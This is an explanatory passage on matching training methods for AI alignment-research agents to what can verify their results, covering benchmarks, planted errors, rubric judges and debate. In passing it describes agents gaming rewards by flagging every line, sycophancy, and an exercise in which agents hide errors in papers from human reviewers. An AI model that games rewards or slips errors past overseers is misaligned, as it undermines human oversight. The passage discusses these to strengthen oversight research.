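The right training method for an alignment task depends mainly on who or what can tell whether the result is right.

| Task | What can check the result | Training that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing a failure that benchmarks measure, such as sycophancy | A program, using data hidden from the agent | Repeated trials against the score, or reinforcement learning from measured results |
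| Finding a flaw that someone planted in a study, or predicting the result of a finished experiment | The known answer | Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward |
| Planning an experiment or reviewing the literature | Experts, if they have time | A rubric and a judge that can see the source, with checks by experts and experiments |
| Deciding whether the evidence shows that a more capable model is safe | Nobody reliably | No direct reward yet, so people should make the decision |

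For measurable failures, trial and error already works, so training the agents is worthwhile only if it makes the search more efficient or finds better methods. The compute required would be manageable. If each of 128 attempts trained a small model for half an hour on one GPU, as in the August study, a training step would take 64 GPU hours, plus the compute for running the agent and scoring the results. A step in Si, Yang and colleagues' language-model environment took about 430 GPU hours. However, their policy learned to repeat two easy ideas, and the alignment agents settled on one method for each problem even without training. Developers would probably need to reward variety, or stop scoring an idea once many attempts have used it. The reward should also measure more than the failure itself, given how much instruction-following fell.

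Tasks with known answers could teach an agent to criticise research. A person or another agent puts an error into a sound study, and the agent in training is rewarded for finding it. Chen and colleagues point to an existing benchmark for finding sabotage in machine learning code that could serve a similar purpose. The reward for finding planted errors is hard to exploit because each error is on record, but false alarms need a penalty or the agent will report every line as suspicious. The agent could also become excellent at finding the errors someone thought to plant and still miss others, such as a file name that gives away a test.

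The rubric method is worth trying for alignment plans and reviews because much of what makes an experiment good is the same throughout machine learning. Developers would need alignment researchers to compare plans during training as well as at the end, since there may be no stronger model to check the judge against if it becomes unreliable. Developers should also carry out some of the plans. Alignment experiments on small models take little compute, and a coding agent could test each plan on a failure that the benchmarks already measure. That would turn part of the third kind of task into the first, and show whether the plans that judges prefer also work.

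Training on approval is most likely to do harm when the task is to judge overall safety. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward, but neither is ready. One is to train an agent on a related task that people can check and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design a better one. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict the wrong thing. The other is to split a hard question into parts that people can judge, as when two agents debate until their disagreement comes down to one checkable point. This suits a chain of logical steps, but a safety assessment depends on many uncertain pieces of evidence that may share a flaw, as with the ten papers, and debate offers no good way to combine them.

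Researchers can still measure progress on such tasks by using answers known from other sources. Bowkis and colleagues suggest questions that are hard for a layperson but easy for a specialist, so that the specialist's answer shows whether an oversight method helped the layperson. They also suggest research questions that people settled after the model's training data ended, and an exercise in which one team of agents hides errors in a collection of papers while people, with help from other agents, try to find them. This exercise would directly measure how often errors by AI agents get past careful human reviewers, a rate that their argument assumes.
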